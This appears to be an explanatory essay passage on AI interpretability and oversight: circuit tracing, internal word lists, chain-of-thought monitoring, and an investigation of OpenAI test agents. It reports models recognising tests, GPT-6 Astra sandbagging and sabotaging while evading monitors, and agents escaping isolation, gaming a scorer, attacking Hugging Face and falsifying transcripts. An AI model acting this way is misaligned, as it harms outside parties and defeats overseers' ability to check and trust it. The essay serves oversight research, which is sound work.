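Evolution strategies also need less computation than before. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that builds each grid of random changes by multiplying much smaller ones. In the simplest case, a 4,096-by-4,096 grid needs 8,192 random numbers instead of almost 17 million. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), Kaya and Hashemi calculated that under a simplified model this shortcut adds only about 0.1 per cent to the sampling noise at that size. They tried an improved version on models with up to 14 billion connections. Evolution strategies are therefore becoming a practical alternative for the last stage of training, but gradient descent still does the earlier and much larger part.

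### What interpretability can explain

Replacing evolution with gradient descent has not made the machines transparent, but interpretability researchers have begun to explain some of what the connections do.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic, traced how a model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found that a pattern of activity for Dallas led to one for Texas, which combined with one for capitals to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas pattern with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Changing the intermediate step changed the answer as the explanation predicted, which is good evidence that the model used that step rather than simply having memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

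Such explanations are still the exception. The researchers wrote that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and even then captured only part of what the model was doing. The one-quarter figure applies only to that chosen set of inputs, and nobody has a good way to measure how much of the model's overall behaviour the method can explain.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) described a way to look for thoughts that a model could put into words but has not. A model's internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers. The researchers calculated how a small change in each number would affect the final layer, both immediately and later in the text, and averaged the effects over a thousand texts. This let them turn any internal state into a ranked list of the words it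 tends to lead to.

Suppose a state has only two numbers, 2 and 1. If each unit of the first adds 0.5 on average to the score for "halfway" and each unit of the second adds 0.3, "halfway" scores 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.3. If the average effects on "dog" are 0.1 and −0.4, "dog" scores −0.2 and comes lower on the list. The effects are averaged across texts because in any single text a number might affect a word for reasons specific to that text.

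When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it just counted. But the word lists for its internal states included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. The researchers call the states that can be built from a few such word patterns the J-space. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes a small part of the brain's activity available for speech and deliberate thought.

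The method can be used in safety testing. In some tests, the lists contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the test. Removing those patterns sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. Ofria had to infer from rising copying rates that his organisms behaved differently in his test environment, but someone testing a language model may be able to see a sign of the same problem inside the model.

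However, most of the patterns the researchers can identify in the model lie outside the J-space. The lists are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic method finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary. The researchers call it "an imperfect tool". A list without suspicious words is therefore weak evidence that nothing suspicious is happening.

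*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is an outside commentary by two neuroscientists. They wrote it after several rounds of discussion with a researcher at Anthropic, while the company's team was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions. The commentary provides useful scrutiny of the report but is not a replication of its findings.

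These findings count against the strongest early claims about opacity. Clarke wrote that the details of an artificial brain would be far too complex for people to understand, yet researchers have understood a few details of current models well enough to change an answer on purpose. Good's more modest expectation, that a theory would partly explain the machine's behaviour, is closer to the current situation. Von Neumann's conjecture remains open. The route from Dallas to Austin has a short description, but much of the rest of the model's computation may not, and failing to find one so far doesn't prove that none exists.

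### Written reasoning and its limits

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is another source of evidence, which the early writers did not anticipate, and other models can monitor it for signs of trouble. It is easier to read than billions of connection strengths, but the model produces it in much the same way as any other text, so it may not be a complete or accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

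On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model was harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could control its chain of thought better and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out certain kinds of sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI's longer technical report calls the change a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

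OpenAI noted that most of this evidence comes from tests in which people told Astra to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by Sol. Astra may therefore behave better than its predecessor and still be harder to check, although a low count of misbehaviour is less reliable when the model is better at evading the monitors. OpenAI concluded that people need ways of examining models that don't depend on the chain of thought.

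Design choices may make grown machines more opaque. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), safety experts were alarmed that Astra uses "looped" transformers, which pass their internal state through the same layers more than once. This lets a model do more of its computation before it produces any text. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models reasoned in steps that people could not read at all. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

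### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested how much people can learn from such records after something goes wrong. OpenAI was testing whether AI agents could exploit known software weaknesses to break into a target and retrieve a piece of data. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages in a system for installing software. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data.

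OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for a total of six days. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened in detail.

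Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that a fault in the test had made impossible. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They did not simply submit the flags, because they assumed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. As far as the investigators knew, OpenAI had included no such check. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the scorer or hide what they had done. The investigators concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and that its main purpose seemed to be learning how the scorer worked.

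The records also showed that one agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from it, either directly or through other agents. Some agents recognised in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined in anyway.

The investigation had limits. Agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though all the falsification that the investigators saw was small in scale. The data were also missing a small fraction of the relevant activity. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They never found out why a large number of agents stopped at about the same time on 12 July. They also misunderstood one of the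 names on the message board until their third visit, an error that a shorter investigation might not have corrected.

The risk that agents would game a score was not new, since GenProg had deleted its answer files years earlier. But OpenAI had not planned for agents that cooperated across supposedly separate tests, and no one could infer from the general risk alone that agents would attack a particular company to improve their score. The investigation is good evidence that people can reconstruct much of what opaque systems did, and the reasons the systems wrote down, when the records are detailed and mostly genuine. Investigators did not have to explain the networks themselves, so their work provides little evidence about whether such an explanation is possible. It also does not show that the written reasons were complete, or that people could have predicted the attack by studying the agents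 beforehand.

In a post reproduced by The Code, one of the investigators wrote that they had "some understanding of the events" and a fairly good overall picture of the agents' reasoning on several important questions. But he expected this kind of work to get harder. The work also has not identified what in training caused the misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would reliably address its causes. METR thought a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months.
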